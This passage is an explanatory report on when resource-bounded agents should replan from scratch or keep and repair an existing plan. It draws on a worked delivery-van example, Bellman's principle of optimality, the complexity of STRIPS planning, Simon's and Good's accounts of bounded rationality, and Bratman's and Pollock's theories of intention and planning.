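# Replanning from scratch versus updating an existing plan in agents with limited computation

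## What a plan is, and two ways of keeping one current

A plan is a set of intended actions, ordered at least in part, that should lead from the present state to a goal. People make plans, and so do robots, warehouse schedulers and software agents. When a plan goes out of date, for example because a road closes or a customer changes an order, the agent can replan from scratch or repair the plan. Replanning from scratch means solving the whole problem again from the current state, without using the old plan or the work that went into it. In plan repair, the agent keeps the plan and changes only the parts that no longer work. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would lose little by starting afresh at every step. Real agents are bounded, meaning that they have limited time, memory and computation, and thinking uses these up. They therefore face the practical problem of when to think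 again and how much of the old plan to keep, which philosophers, psychologists, control engineers and AI researchers have all worked on.

### A delivery round

A van has to take parcels from a depot to six addresses, A to F, and come back. A ring road joins the seven places in the order depot, A, B, C, D, E, F, depot, and each stretch takes 10 minutes. Direct roads join all the remaining pairs. The roads between C and E and between D and F take 12 minutes, and the rest take 20.

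The *state* is where the van is, which parcels are still aboard and which roads are open. An *action* is driving along one road and handing over any parcel due at the far end. The *goal* is an empty van back at the depot. In the automated planning textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) formalize this as a system Σ = (S, A, γ, cost), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from doing action a in state s, and is undefined where a is impossible. A plan is a finite sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, and its cost is the sum of their costs. It solves the problem if γ(s₀, π), the state it leads to from the starting state s₀, is a goal state. This definition is narrower than the one above because it puts the actions in strict order and leaves out whether anyone intends to carry them out.

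The fastest plan is to drive round the ring, which takes seven actions and 70 minutes. Going the other way takes just as long, so suppose the planner picks A first. The *plan space* is the set of all plans the agent could consider from where it is. Even if the van never passes through a place twice, there are 720 plans here, one for each order of the six stops, and the number climbs steeply as stops are added.

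A *policy* is larger than a plan because it gives an action for every state, including states the agent never expects to be in. With all roads open, the round has 256 possible combinations of position and undelivered parcels, and the plan covers the seven that the van will pass through. If any of the 21 roads might be closed, a full policy needs an entry for up to half a billion states. A driver who had one would never have to replan, since the table would already give the right turn at every roadblock, but someone would first have to fill in the table.

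Suppose the road from C to D closes after the van has left. The simplest planning models assume that the world changes only when the agent acts, so they cannot predict the closure, and a plan that is correct in the model fails on the street. Ghallab and colleagues, who write that planning does not "lay an iron rail all the way to the goal", treat such failures as normal in open, changing surroundings.

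### Two loops

A program that merely ran down the list of actions would stop at C and report failure. Ghallab and colleagues give two procedures that do better, both of which were already in an earlier textbook, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016). Each relies on a planner called Lookahead, which takes a model, a state and a goal and returns a plan. The first procedure, Run-Lookahead, calls it before every action:

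```
Run-Lookahead(model, goal)
  repeat
    state ← what the agent now observes
    if state meets goal: stop (success)
    plan ← Lookahead(model, state, goal)
    if no plan was found: stop (failure)
    do the first action of plan
```

The second, Run-Lazy-Lookahead, holds on to its plan and checks it:

```
Run-Lazy-Lookahead(model, goal)
  plan ← empty
  repeat
    state ← what the agent now observes
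    if state meets goal: stop (success)
    if plan is empty, or Simulate(model, state, goal, plan) fails:
        plan ← Lookahead(model, state, goal)
        if no plan was found: stop (failure)
    take the first action off plan and do it
```

Simulate runs the rest of the plan forward in the model and reports whether it still works. It can be as simple as checking that the remaining actions end in a goal state, or as elaborate as a physics simulation.

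On the delivery round, both vans set off for A, B and C. At C the driver sees the barrier. Three stops remain, and two of the six possible orders begin with the closed road. The fastest of the other four is E, D, F and home, which takes 44 minutes, so the whole round now takes 74 minutes instead of 70.

| Van is at | Run-Lookahead | Run-Lazy-Lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | planner call 1 | planner call 1 (no plan yet) |
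| A | planner call 2 | check: plan works |
| B | planner call 3 | check: plan works |
| C | planner call 4 | check: plan fails; planner call 2 |
| E | planner call 5 | check: plan works |
| D | planner call 6 | check: plan works |
| F | planner call 7 | check: plan works |
| Depot | goal reached | goal reached |

So Run-Lookahead calls the planner seven times, once for each action. Run-Lazy-Lookahead calls it twice and makes six checks. A check usually takes much less computation than a call to the planner, because it follows one plan forward, while the planner has to search among many.

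The ratio of seven calls to two overstates the computation saved on this round, though, because the problem shrinks with every parcel delivered. A planner that compared every order still possible for the remaining stops would look at 872 orders in the seven calls and 724 in the two, since the first call accounts for 720 of them either way. The gap would be far wider for a van that picked up new parcels all day, because each call would be about as hard as the first.

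The check also covers actions after the next one. If the driver heard about the closure by radio at A, Simulate would run the old plan forward, reach the closed road and fail while the driver was still two stops from the barrier. On this map the early warning wouldn't change the new route, but on a map with more alternative routes, it could help the driver avoid a detour.

The lazy loop misses chances to improve a plan that still works. Suppose the van has reached E, with D and F still to visit, and a traffic jam between D and the depot clears, so that the drive takes five minutes instead of 20. The best way to finish is now F, D, depot, which takes 27 minutes. Run-Lookahead finds this route because it plans again at E. Run-Lazy-Lookahead checks its old plan, finds that it still works, and keeps the van on D, F, depot, which takes 32 minutes. Ghallab and colleagues name finding such improvements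 as the potential advantage of planning at every step.

Neither loop requires Lookahead to plan all the way to the goal. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the agent plans, and a short one reduces the computation each call needs. But it can also leave out information that matters. From C, after the closure, a planner with a horizon of two actions calculates that E then D and E then F both take 22 minutes. It has no basis for choosing between them, even though finishing takes ten minutes longer if the agent visits F first. In some environments, a short horizon can lead the agent into a state from which it cannot reach the goal.

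When the horizon is short, how often the lazy loop replans depends on what Simulate counts as failure. If Simulate checks whether the remaining plan ends at the goal, nearly every two-action plan fails, and the loop calls the planner six times on this round, almost as often as Run-Lookahead. If Simulate checks only whether the remaining actions are still possible, the loop calls the planner four times.

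### What an agent can keep between steps

An agent can carry at least three things from one step to the next, and it can keep some without the others. Saying only that one loop keeps its plan and the other does not is therefore imprecise.

The plan is the list of stops. Run-Lookahead uses the first stop and discards the rest, while Run-Lazy-Lookahead keeps the list until it ends or fails a check.

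Another is the work that produced the plan. Suppose that the planner at the depot found its route by working backwards, noting the quickest way to finish from each place with each set of parcels left. Its notes would include a time of 32 minutes from E with D and F left, and 40 minutes from F with D and E left. Neither route uses the road from C to D, so both times are still correct after the closure. At C, the planner can add the 12-minute drive to E to the first time and the 20-minute drive to F to the second. The totals are 44 and 60 minutes, so the new best plan is to go to E first, and finding it took two additions and a comparison. The old plan was no use from C onwards, but the notes supplied nearly everything the new one needed, and neither loop, as written, keeps them.

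The last is the commitment to carry the plan out. Two drivers can hold the same list of stops while one treats it as settled and the other asks at every address whether to go on with it. An observer might not be able to tell them apart. The two loops send the van down the same roads as far as C, but only one of them has kept its plan. The difference shows when other people are involved. The customer at D expected the van 40 minutes into the round, and it now arrives after 52. Ghallab and colleagues mention these reasons to repair a plan and keep most of it: promises of this kind, resources already obtained for later steps, and the confusion of users who see a plan change radically over a trivial problem. Commitment also limits how much an agent has to think about.

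### Eisenhower's remark

Dwight Eisenhower made the best-known remark on the subject: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library gives this wording, from a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957, while he was US president. He called it a statement "heard long ago in the Army". In a 1950 letter, quoted in *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), he had credited a very successful soldier, whom he did not name, with an earlier version, which said that peacetime plans have "no particular value" but peacetime planning is "indispensable". The other common wording, with "useless" and "indispensable", comes from Richard Nixon's *Six Crises* (1962), according to the quotation site WIST (2010). In that version, Eisenhower was talking about preparing for battle.

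Eisenhower led up to the line in his 1957 speech with a story, which *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints at length. Before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth, Kansas, set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. A group of reformers thought it silly to practise on French ground when the college could use maps of places where an American army might fight. They brought in maps of Leavenworth and of Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. Eisenhower told the audience that about two years later the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

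The main claim holds up. A notice from the period, reproduced by the University of Illinois (2016), describes a new war-game map of Fort Leavenworth and says that a similar map of the Gettysburg area has been started and that the cheapest map until then was German. The figure of "two years" seems imprecise, since a library catalogue dates the Leavenworth map, which the Army Service Schools (1913) published, to 1909–13, and American troops did not reach the front in France until the autumn of 1917.

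The story's lesson is less clear. Joint Force Quarterly, a US military journal, takes it to be that the skills the officers gained by planning mattered more than the plans they produced, which fits the line that follows. But the story could equally support the complaint that the college threw out the right maps, and that officers who had studied the ground in Lorraine would have been better off when they got there.

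Eisenhower explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned for it. For him, the first step was to take the plans off the shelf, "throw them out the window" and start again. But someone who has not been planning cannot start intelligently, so he saw planning as a way to stay "steeped in the character of the problem".

The argument needs more support at one point, because an unexpected event does not necessarily ruin the whole plan. Nobody expected the closure between C and D, yet four of the seven drives in the original round were also in the round the van actually made. A war may leave less of a plan intact than a roadblock does. How much survives depends on the case and cannot be worked out from the definition of an emergency.

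Eisenhower would drop the plan and the commitment to it, but keep what the planner learned. In this report, replanning from scratch means doing without that earlier work too, so his approach is closer to the van at C with its two saved figures.

People who quote the saying tend to mean one of two things, which need separate tests. One is that planning produces knowledge that remains useful even after the plan is gone. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, held something like this view. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which discusses the yearly review of basic policy, he valued the agencies' work in preparing the policy paper far more than its text. Matuschak, in *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything*, suggests that planning works out some of the branches and considerations in advance, which makes it easier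 to improvise later. If so, an agent that loses its plan should find a good new one faster than an agent that never planned, and it should be possible to identify the knowledge it kept.

On the other reading, an agent should never commit to a plan and should be ready to drop it whenever the situation changes, which in practice comes close to Run-Lookahead. This claim is much stronger than the first and does not follow from it. Cutler accepted the first and still wrote that the text had great value for those who had to "use and rely on it". Testing the second reading requires comparing agents that stick to their plans with agents that keep reconsidering them, and counting thinking time against both.

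## What it costs to plan from scratch at every step

If Run-Lookahead had unlimited computation and could plan instantly, it would compare every possible plan from the current state to the goal before each action, then take the first action of the best one. By its own estimates, this ideal replanner would never do worse than an agent that kept its plan, because it could always choose the rest of the old plan again if no other plan were better. It would also catch every opportunity, such as the cleared jam between D and the depot that the lazy loop missed.

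If the replanner wrongly estimated that the jam had cleared, it would still switch to F, D, depot, and the drive would take 42 minutes instead of 32. The guarantee also covers only what the planner's objective includes. A planner that minimizes driving time alone will reorder the stops to save one minute, even if two customers then have to wait in for longer. If broken promises matter, the designer has to give them weight in the objective.

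### When planning again changes nothing

Often the ideal replanner gains nothing over an agent that keeps its plan. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the reason, which he called the principle of optimality. According to Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, whatever the first decisions of an optimal policy are, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state that the first ones lead to. (He first defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, which in the terms used here is a plan.)

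To prove this, suppose that the best plan from the depot starts with A, B and C, but that there is a faster way to finish from C than the plan's. Then the van could follow the plan to C and finish the faster way, and the whole round would be faster than the best plan, which is impossible. *Dynamic programming and discrete-time optimal control* gives an everyday example. The fastest route from Prague to Ostrava goes via Brno, so friends who start from Brno can follow the rest of that route without looking one up.

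The principle leads to a recursion. Write V(s) for the lowest cost of reaching the goal from state s. Then V(s) is zero at a goal state, and everywhere else

V(s) = min over actions a of [cost(a) + V(γ(s, a))].

The driver applied one step of this formula at C after the closure, comparing 12 + 32 minutes through E with 20 + 40 through F. The formula also shows why recomputing can't improve the plan when everything goes as expected. To find the best first action, the planner already had to compute the value of the state that action leads to. If the agent reaches that state and computes the value again, it gets the same number. The rest of the old plan achieves that value, and another plan could at most match it.

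So a fresh plan can improve on an optimal old one only if there is news or the model has improved. The news might be a closed road, a cleared jam or a cancelled order. The model might improve because the agent notices that the road from C to E takes 15 minutes in practice rather than 12.

Replanning can also help when the agent has learned nothing new, if the earlier planner didn't look ahead to the end of the round. At C, after the closure, a planner with a horizon of three actions is no better than the two-action planner at choosing between D and F as the stop after E. One stop later, at E, it has no new information, but three actions are now enough to reach the depot and finish the round, so it picks D.

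If the model gives each road a probability of being closed, a plan that is a fixed list of actions can still fail, and the agent then has a reason to replan. An optimal policy already covers those outcomes. However, *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which an optimal policy contains a foolish action for a state that the agent reaches with probability zero. Such an action doesn't affect the policy's expected value, so optimizing doesn't remove it. If the model wrongly rules out a state, the agent could therefore reach that state with a policy that prescribes a bad action there.

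### Counting the sequences

The direct method of planning is to list every sequence of decisions and compare the results, which Bellman found "often not practical". With K options at each of N steps, there are Kᴺ sequences, so three options at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion.

If the task has a fixed end, planning again at every step takes far less than 20 times the computation of planning once, because each call has one step fewer to plan. With three options per step, the second call compares a third as many sequences as the first, the third call a ninth as many, and so on. The total is 3²⁰ + 3¹⁹ + … + 3, or about 5.2 billion sequences, which is about 1.5 times as many as the first call alone. With ten options per step, replanning would add only about a ninth.

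The saving disappears if the horizon doesn't shrink, as with the van that picks up new parcels all day. If the van plans 20 steps ahead before each of 100 steps, it does the full 20-step search 100 times. The table assumes a computer that compares a million sequences a second.

| How the agent plans | Planner calls | Sequences compared | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, one plan | 1 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
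| 20 steps, replanning what is left at every step | 20 | 5.2 billion | 87 minutes |
| 100 steps, a new 20-step plan every 20 steps | 5 | 17.4 billion | 4.8 hours |
| 100 steps, a new 20-step plan at every step | 100 | 349 billion | 4 days |

The totals don't show when the agent has to do the computation. In the second row, two thirds of it comes before the first action. If the van leaves in the morning, the computer can do that part overnight. The second call takes 19 minutes and the third about six, both while the van is on the road. From the ninth call on, each takes about half a second or less. An agent could therefore replan in time at each of the last 12 steps but not at the second, even though the total for the whole task looks modest.

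Suppose the agent has one second to think before each action. At a million sequences a second, it can look 12 steps ahead. Because each extra step triples the work, a computer 1,000 times faster would extend that to only 18 steps.

People are much slower than this. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues) reviews brain recordings in which people seem to simulate future states one after another. The fastest sequences take 40 milliseconds per step, and a slower process, probably closer to what planning feels like, takes about 800 milliseconds. At these speeds, a person would need between six and a half and 130 years to simulate each state in the 20-step tree once.

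An agent that runs out of time can look less far ahead or plan less often. People seem to do both. In one experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, disks of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen and participants traced a path through them, earning more for larger disks. Participants tended to look less far ahead or recalculate less often, while keeping each calculation just as precise.

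These figures overstate how much computation a good planner needs, because many action sequences lead to the same state. If the 20 steps can lead to only 1,000 different states, Bellman's recursion needs at most 20 × 1,000 × 3 = 60,000 small calculations instead of 3.5 billion comparisons. Whether planning is feasible then depends on the number of states, which doubles with each new fact that can be true or false.

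### How hard planning is in general

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives the standard result on whether a cleverer algorithm could get around this. STRIPS is a simple language for describing planning problems, named after a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. In the propositional version, a state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.

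Describing the delivery round takes 34 facts: seven for the van's position, six for the parcels aboard and 21 for the open roads. There are 42 actions, one for each direction along each road. To drive from C to D, the van has to be at C and the road has to be open. Afterwards the van is at D, it is no longer at C, and the parcel for D is no longer aboard. The description would fit on a page or two, yet it covers the half-billion states mentioned earlier.

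Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists in this language is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it quickly. A fast way to decide whether a plan exists would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in PSPACE.

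The first half of the proof shows that planning needs little memory. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, because the loop between the two visits could be cut out, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether some plan gets from one state to another within N steps, a program can try every state as the halfway point and test each half in the same way. It halves N at most n times and stores only a few states for each halving, but its running time can be enormous.

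The other half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in the class. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes them. Bylander uses facts to record the tape, the head's position and the machine's internal state, and actions to represent its steps. The goal is a fact that becomes true only if the machine accepts its input. A general planner could therefore determine the outcome of any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory. Actions with two preconditions and two effects are enough for this.

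Simplifying the planning language further doesn't help much. If actions can make facts true but never false, the problem becomes NP-complete, so a short proposed plan is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, study actions with just one precondition and one effect. Planning with such actions is still at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and its exact complexity is unknown.

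None of this proves that planning must take exponential time. Whether P equals NP (whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly) was still an open question in December 2026, as was the corresponding question for PSPACE. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm for satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves that its algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard these problems are. OpenAI's algorithm, at least, does not yet help practical planners. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it is still an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in a computer's memory.

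Bylander's planner knows exactly what each action will do. Suppose instead that every action has two possible outcomes. A five-step plan then needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices to cover every possible outcome. With three options for each choice, there are about 618 trillion such plans, compared with 243 sequences when each action has only one outcome. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether some plan is likely enough to succeed is EXP-complete in general, which means that provably no polynomial-time method exists. In some cases, the only plans that work are so large that writing them down takes exponential space.

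That result still assumes the agent always sees what state it is in. If it doesn't, it has to plan for every state it might be in, and perhaps take some actions just to find out which one it is. Five true-or-false facts give 32 states, but 4.3 billion sets of states that the agent might be unable to tell apart.

These results all describe the worst case, and a particular problem may be easy. Anyone can rearrange stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up, although finding the shortest way to do it is NP-hard. Bylander found that under certain assumptions about which problems come up, an efficient method solves most of them. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider, 2013) says that heuristic planners work "surprisingly well in practical settings" and that starting from an old plan doesn't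 remove the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good tools now solve or approximate many of the cases of NP-complete problems that come up in practice. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he adds that such tools could work well on the problems people care about even if P differs from NP.

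Rare hard cases can still be a problem for an agent that replans at every step, because it calls the planner so often. Suppose one call in 100 runs far over time, and the calls are independent. An agent that makes five calls has a 5% chance of at least one such overrun, and one that makes 100 calls has a 63% chance. Successive calls on the same task are probably not independent, so the real figures would differ, but frequent replanning relies on the planner being fast nearly every time.

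### Ignoring the cost of thought, or counting it

Bylander argues that an intractable theory cannot explain intelligence, since no intelligent creature has time to carry out intractable computations. Decades earlier, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made a related objection to economics in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that the usual theory of rational choice required people to know all their options and work out all the consequences, which they lack the information and computing power to do. He wanted a theory of the choices that such limited agents could make, and this became known as bounded rationality.

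Simon's best-known proposal is that people *satisfice*. They set a level that would be good enough, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. They raise the level if good options turn up easily and lower it if none do. On the original delivery round, the best order takes 70 minutes, and 34 of the 720 orders take 90 minutes or less. A driver who tries orders at random and accepts the first that takes 90 minutes or less would check about 21 on average. The chosen order could take up to 20 minutes longer than the best one, so whether satisficing is sensible here depends on how long it takes to check each order.

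In *Twenty-Seven Principles of Rationality* (1971), the statistician I. J. Good included that trade-off in one of two standards of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximizes expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. The ideal replanner meets this standard but not type II rationality, which requires the agent to take the time and effort of thinking into account when it maximizes expected utility.

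Suppose the van is at E, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the jam near D has cleared. Replanning would save five minutes if the jam has cleared and nothing otherwise, so the expected gain is half a minute. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in action minus the loss from time spent thinking. If the driver has to stop for a minute to replan, that value is minus half a minute. The driver should still replan under the type I standard, but should go on to D under type II.

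Good and Simon disagree more about the agent's goal than about its behaviour. Good's agent still looks for the best choice, but also takes into account the computation used in deciding. Simon's agent accepts a choice that is good enough, so it doesn't need to estimate what a longer search would find.

Good's approach leads to a regress. The driver at E had to know the odds that the jam had cleared and how much that would save. Working this out also takes time, so the driver would first have to decide whether it was worth doing. That decision takes time too, which raises the same question again. If the agent has to settle each question optimally before starting on the one below, it never chooses a road.

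An agent that plans by building a tree of possible futures must decide whether to extend the tree, and in which direction. Kuperwajs and colleagues call this the metalevel problem. A driver comparing 720 possible routes could examine them in any sequence and stop at any point. The number of sequences that cover all 720 has 1,747 digits, so finding the best way to plan the delivery round is a far bigger problem than planning the round itself.

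The regress is fatal only if the agent has to do all of this optimizing itself, on the spot. It can stop at any level by following a rule without evaluating it, such as a time limit, a habit or Simon's "good enough". The rule won't be exactly optimal, but an outside observer can still judge it by Good's standard, adding up the agent's gains and the computation it uses over many cases. For example, a dispatcher could try several time limits on a year of past rounds, pick the one with the lowest total of planning and driving time, and give it to every driver. The trial might take weeks of computing, but the dispatcher runs it only once, and the drivers spend no time on it.

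## Using a settled plan to limit further deliberation

Settling on a plan can reduce how much an agent has to deliberate later. A driver who has decided to visit addresses A, B and C in that order doesn't have to compare routes again at each stop, and can think about where to park instead. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this point in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

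### Intentions and partial plans

The textbook definition of a plan leaves out intention, which Bratman treats as an attitude distinct from belief and desire because it has a different role. A driver can want both to finish by four and to have a long lunch, even if there is no time for both. But an intention settles what the driver will do, so intending both would be a mistake. Some philosophers reply that an intention is only a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the dispute hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent, since intentions can have their own role in the design whatever they are made of.

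*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), which Bratman wrote with the AI researchers Israel and Pollack, describes such a design for the part of an agent that decides what to do. The paper uses the word "plan" only for a plan that the agent has adopted. A recipe that the agent merely knows, such as how to change a tyre, belongs to its *plan library*, which is part of its beliefs.

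Adopted plans are usually partial. They can leave some time unfilled. For example, someone might plan a morning lecture, a meeting and a trip to collect a child from school, but leave the time between them open. Plans can also set a goal without specifying how to reach it. A person can decide to buy a book on the way back from the lecture before knowing which route to take or which credit card to use.

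Leaving a plan's details open suits an agent that can't foresee much, because it would often have to change details that it settled far in advance. The philosopher John Pollock adds in *Planning Agents* that a loose plan leaves room for other plans. Someone who intends to run an errand this afternoon rarely gains anything by fixing it for 3:07:13, and if they leave the time open, they can still fit in a meeting that comes up at three. People also decide to fly to Los Angeles before they know the flight times, and look those up when they need to buy a ticket.

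Bratman and his co-authors expect an agent's plans to have means-end coherence, among other things. This means that the agent has to fill in its plans before it is too late to carry them out, which gives it a specific question to think about. Someone who intends to read a certain book today has to choose between the library and the bookshop, which is a much smaller question than what to do with the day.

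Plans should also be consistent, so that the agent could carry them all out together if its beliefs were true. An agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch can't consistently plan to pay cash for a book, but it can plan to buy the book without deciding how to pay, since it could use a card.

Plans should be stable, meaning that they resist reconsideration. An agent that kept reconsidering its plans would have to keep weighing the options they had ruled out. It would also be unable to rely on those plans when making others. For example, someone who firmly intends to be at a meeting can arrange the rest of the day on the assumption of being there.

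### One new option, step by step

The 1988 architecture, later called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), has separate stores for the agent's beliefs, desires, plan library and adopted plans.

The van is at B, 20 minutes into the round, and all the roads are open. The driver intends to go on to C, D, E and F, and has told the customer at D to expect the van at 40 minutes. The customer at E, who is due a parcel at 50 minutes, rings to offer an extra £15 if it comes by 45. The driver could do this by going straight from C to E, arriving at 42 minutes. He or she would then visit D and F and reach the depot at 74 minutes instead of 70.

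The *means-end reasoner* looks for ways to fill in the agent's existing plans. At B, it might propose two places to park at C. It wouldn't propose going to E early, because nothing in the plan calls for that.

That proposal comes from the *opportunity analyser*, which responds to changes the agent notices, including threats and welcome surprises. The phone call changes what the driver believes, and the analyser proposes visiting E before D.

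The *compatibility filter* then checks the option against the adopted plans. The van can't visit E first and still be at D at 40 minutes, so the option fails. If the driver had left the order of D and E open and promised nothing, the option would have passed.

The *filter override mechanism* runs alongside this filter and specifies when the agent should suspend part of its plan. Suppose the company has told its drivers to consider any offer above £10. The £15 offer meets that condition, so the driver reconsiders whether to visit D before E but keeps the rest of the plan, including the drive to C. If the customer had offered £5, the driver would have kept to the plan without comparing the two routes.

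The *deliberation process* begins only now. It weighs £15 against four more minutes of driving and a 12-minute delay for the customer at D. The agent may still keep the old plan, since an override only makes it compare that plan with the new option. If the driver chooses E, the new intention enters the plan, and the means-end reasoner has to work out further steps, such as how to warn the customer at D. Cariani separates the question of when to reopen a decision from the question of how to change the rest of the plan if that decision changes.

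Filtering saves computation only if it takes much less than deliberation does. Bratman and colleagues suggest a narrow test, such as whether a new action overlaps in time or place with an intended one. A program can check this in polynomial time for an important class of cases. A filter can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets some incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks some compatible ones.

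Martha Pollack (not to be confused with John Pollock), who co-wrote the 1988 paper, later led a project on software that manages a person's plans. Her *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (2001) describes algorithms that check whether a new plan fits the existing ones, even when steps have set times, durations or conditional branches. If the new plan fits only under extra conditions, such as lunch ending by two, the algorithms also return those conditions.

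An agent may have to give up an intention even when no new option has appeared. When the road from C to D closes, the driver can no longer intend to use it. The larger intention, to deliver D's parcel, remains, so the means-end reasoner looks for another way to do so. The driver doesn't have to reconsider whether to deliver to D at all. If the abandoned intention served no larger one, the agent doesn't look for a replacement, though the desire behind it may lead to a new plan later.

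### When the filter helps and when it harms

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when an incompatible option triggers an override and *bold* when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot sent to repair a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie expects a burnt-out picture tube and brings a replacement.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, then turns it up | Caution pays, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
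| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, then repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because deciding costs more than the repair saves |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | Caution doesn't pay, because the extra thought changes nothing |
| A spare tube on site is worse than the one Rosie brought | Keeps to the plan | Boldness pays |
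| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Keeps to the plan | Boldness doesn't pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | Keeps to the plan | Boldness pays |

In the last case, Rosie fits the worse of two tubes but would have chosen the better one after thinking about it. Bratman and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the effort of thinking and switching would have outweighed the benefit of the better tube.

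No override mechanism can always avoid both wasted deliberation and missed improvements. To reconsider its plan only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, the robot would have to know the result of its deliberation beforehand, and then it would not need to deliberate. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation, but the robot then misses more worthwhile changes.

A designer might accept losses of this kind because comparing options every time can take more time than it saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that Rosie finds a spare tube on each of 100 jobs and that comparing tubes takes five minutes. On ten of the jobs, the spare is better and saves 20 minutes of later work. Comparing every time takes 500 minutes and saves 200, so a robot that never compares is 300 minutes better off, although it misses a net gain of 15 minutes on each of those ten jobs. If a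 better spare saved 80 minutes instead, comparing every time would take the same 500 minutes but save 800, and the designer should accept the 90 useless comparisons.

How sensitive an agent's override should be depends on the situations the agent is likely to face, and researchers have since measured this in simulations of bold and cautious agents. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent could adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

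They left open what should trigger an override. The agent could reconsider whenever the new option is much more desirable overall than the intended one, but Cariani objects that this would save little computation, because deliberation consists mostly of working out overall desirability. Cariani's own rule uses single factors that the agent already knows, such as payment or distance, and reopens the question if the new option is much better on at least one. The £15 offer could trigger it on payment alone. The rule takes little computation, but it would miss an option that was slightly better on every factor, and it would make the driver stop to consider a very well-paid job 200 miles away.

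### Improving one large plan a little at a time

Bratman's agent keeps its plan because rethinking uses up limited computation. John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that there is another reason not to look for the best plan, because outside small, closed problems there usually isn't one. He argues against the rule that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value, meaning the average value of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

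His example is a robot that has to take a copy of a document to one of two offices. Going to the first office is worth 10 and going to the second is worth 8, so the first looks better. But going to the second and then recharging the battery is worth 13. Going to the first and recharging is worth 15, and adding another errand can reverse the order again. Every plan has a better competitor, so under the rule the robot can't adopt any of them.

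Banning combined plans wouldn't help, because they are sometimes the right ones. A truck could carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver in one trip, but the load might damage its springs. If there is time, two trips may be better, and that plan combines two separate errands.

An agent can't add errands to a plan that covers the rest of its life, so it could in principle rank such plans. But each plan would have to be a full policy, which no realistic agent could construct. If situations differed in only 300 true-or-false features, the policy would have to cover 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, for which Pollock cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸.

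People often find a good plan without considering most of these situations. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Removing a block earns $100, and each press costs $2. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and the arm picks up a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. The first press of a button has a 55% chance of success and is worth $53 on average. Pressing again for a block that is still there is worth only $8 on average, because that block must be greasy. Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the time that handled probabilities and values, and found that none could solve the problem.

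Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent merges all the plans that it has adopted but not yet carried out into one *master plan*, which covers only the situations that the smaller plans mention. If M is the master plan, C is a proposed change and EV is expected value, the change is worth

MEV(C, M) = EV(M after change C) − EV(M).

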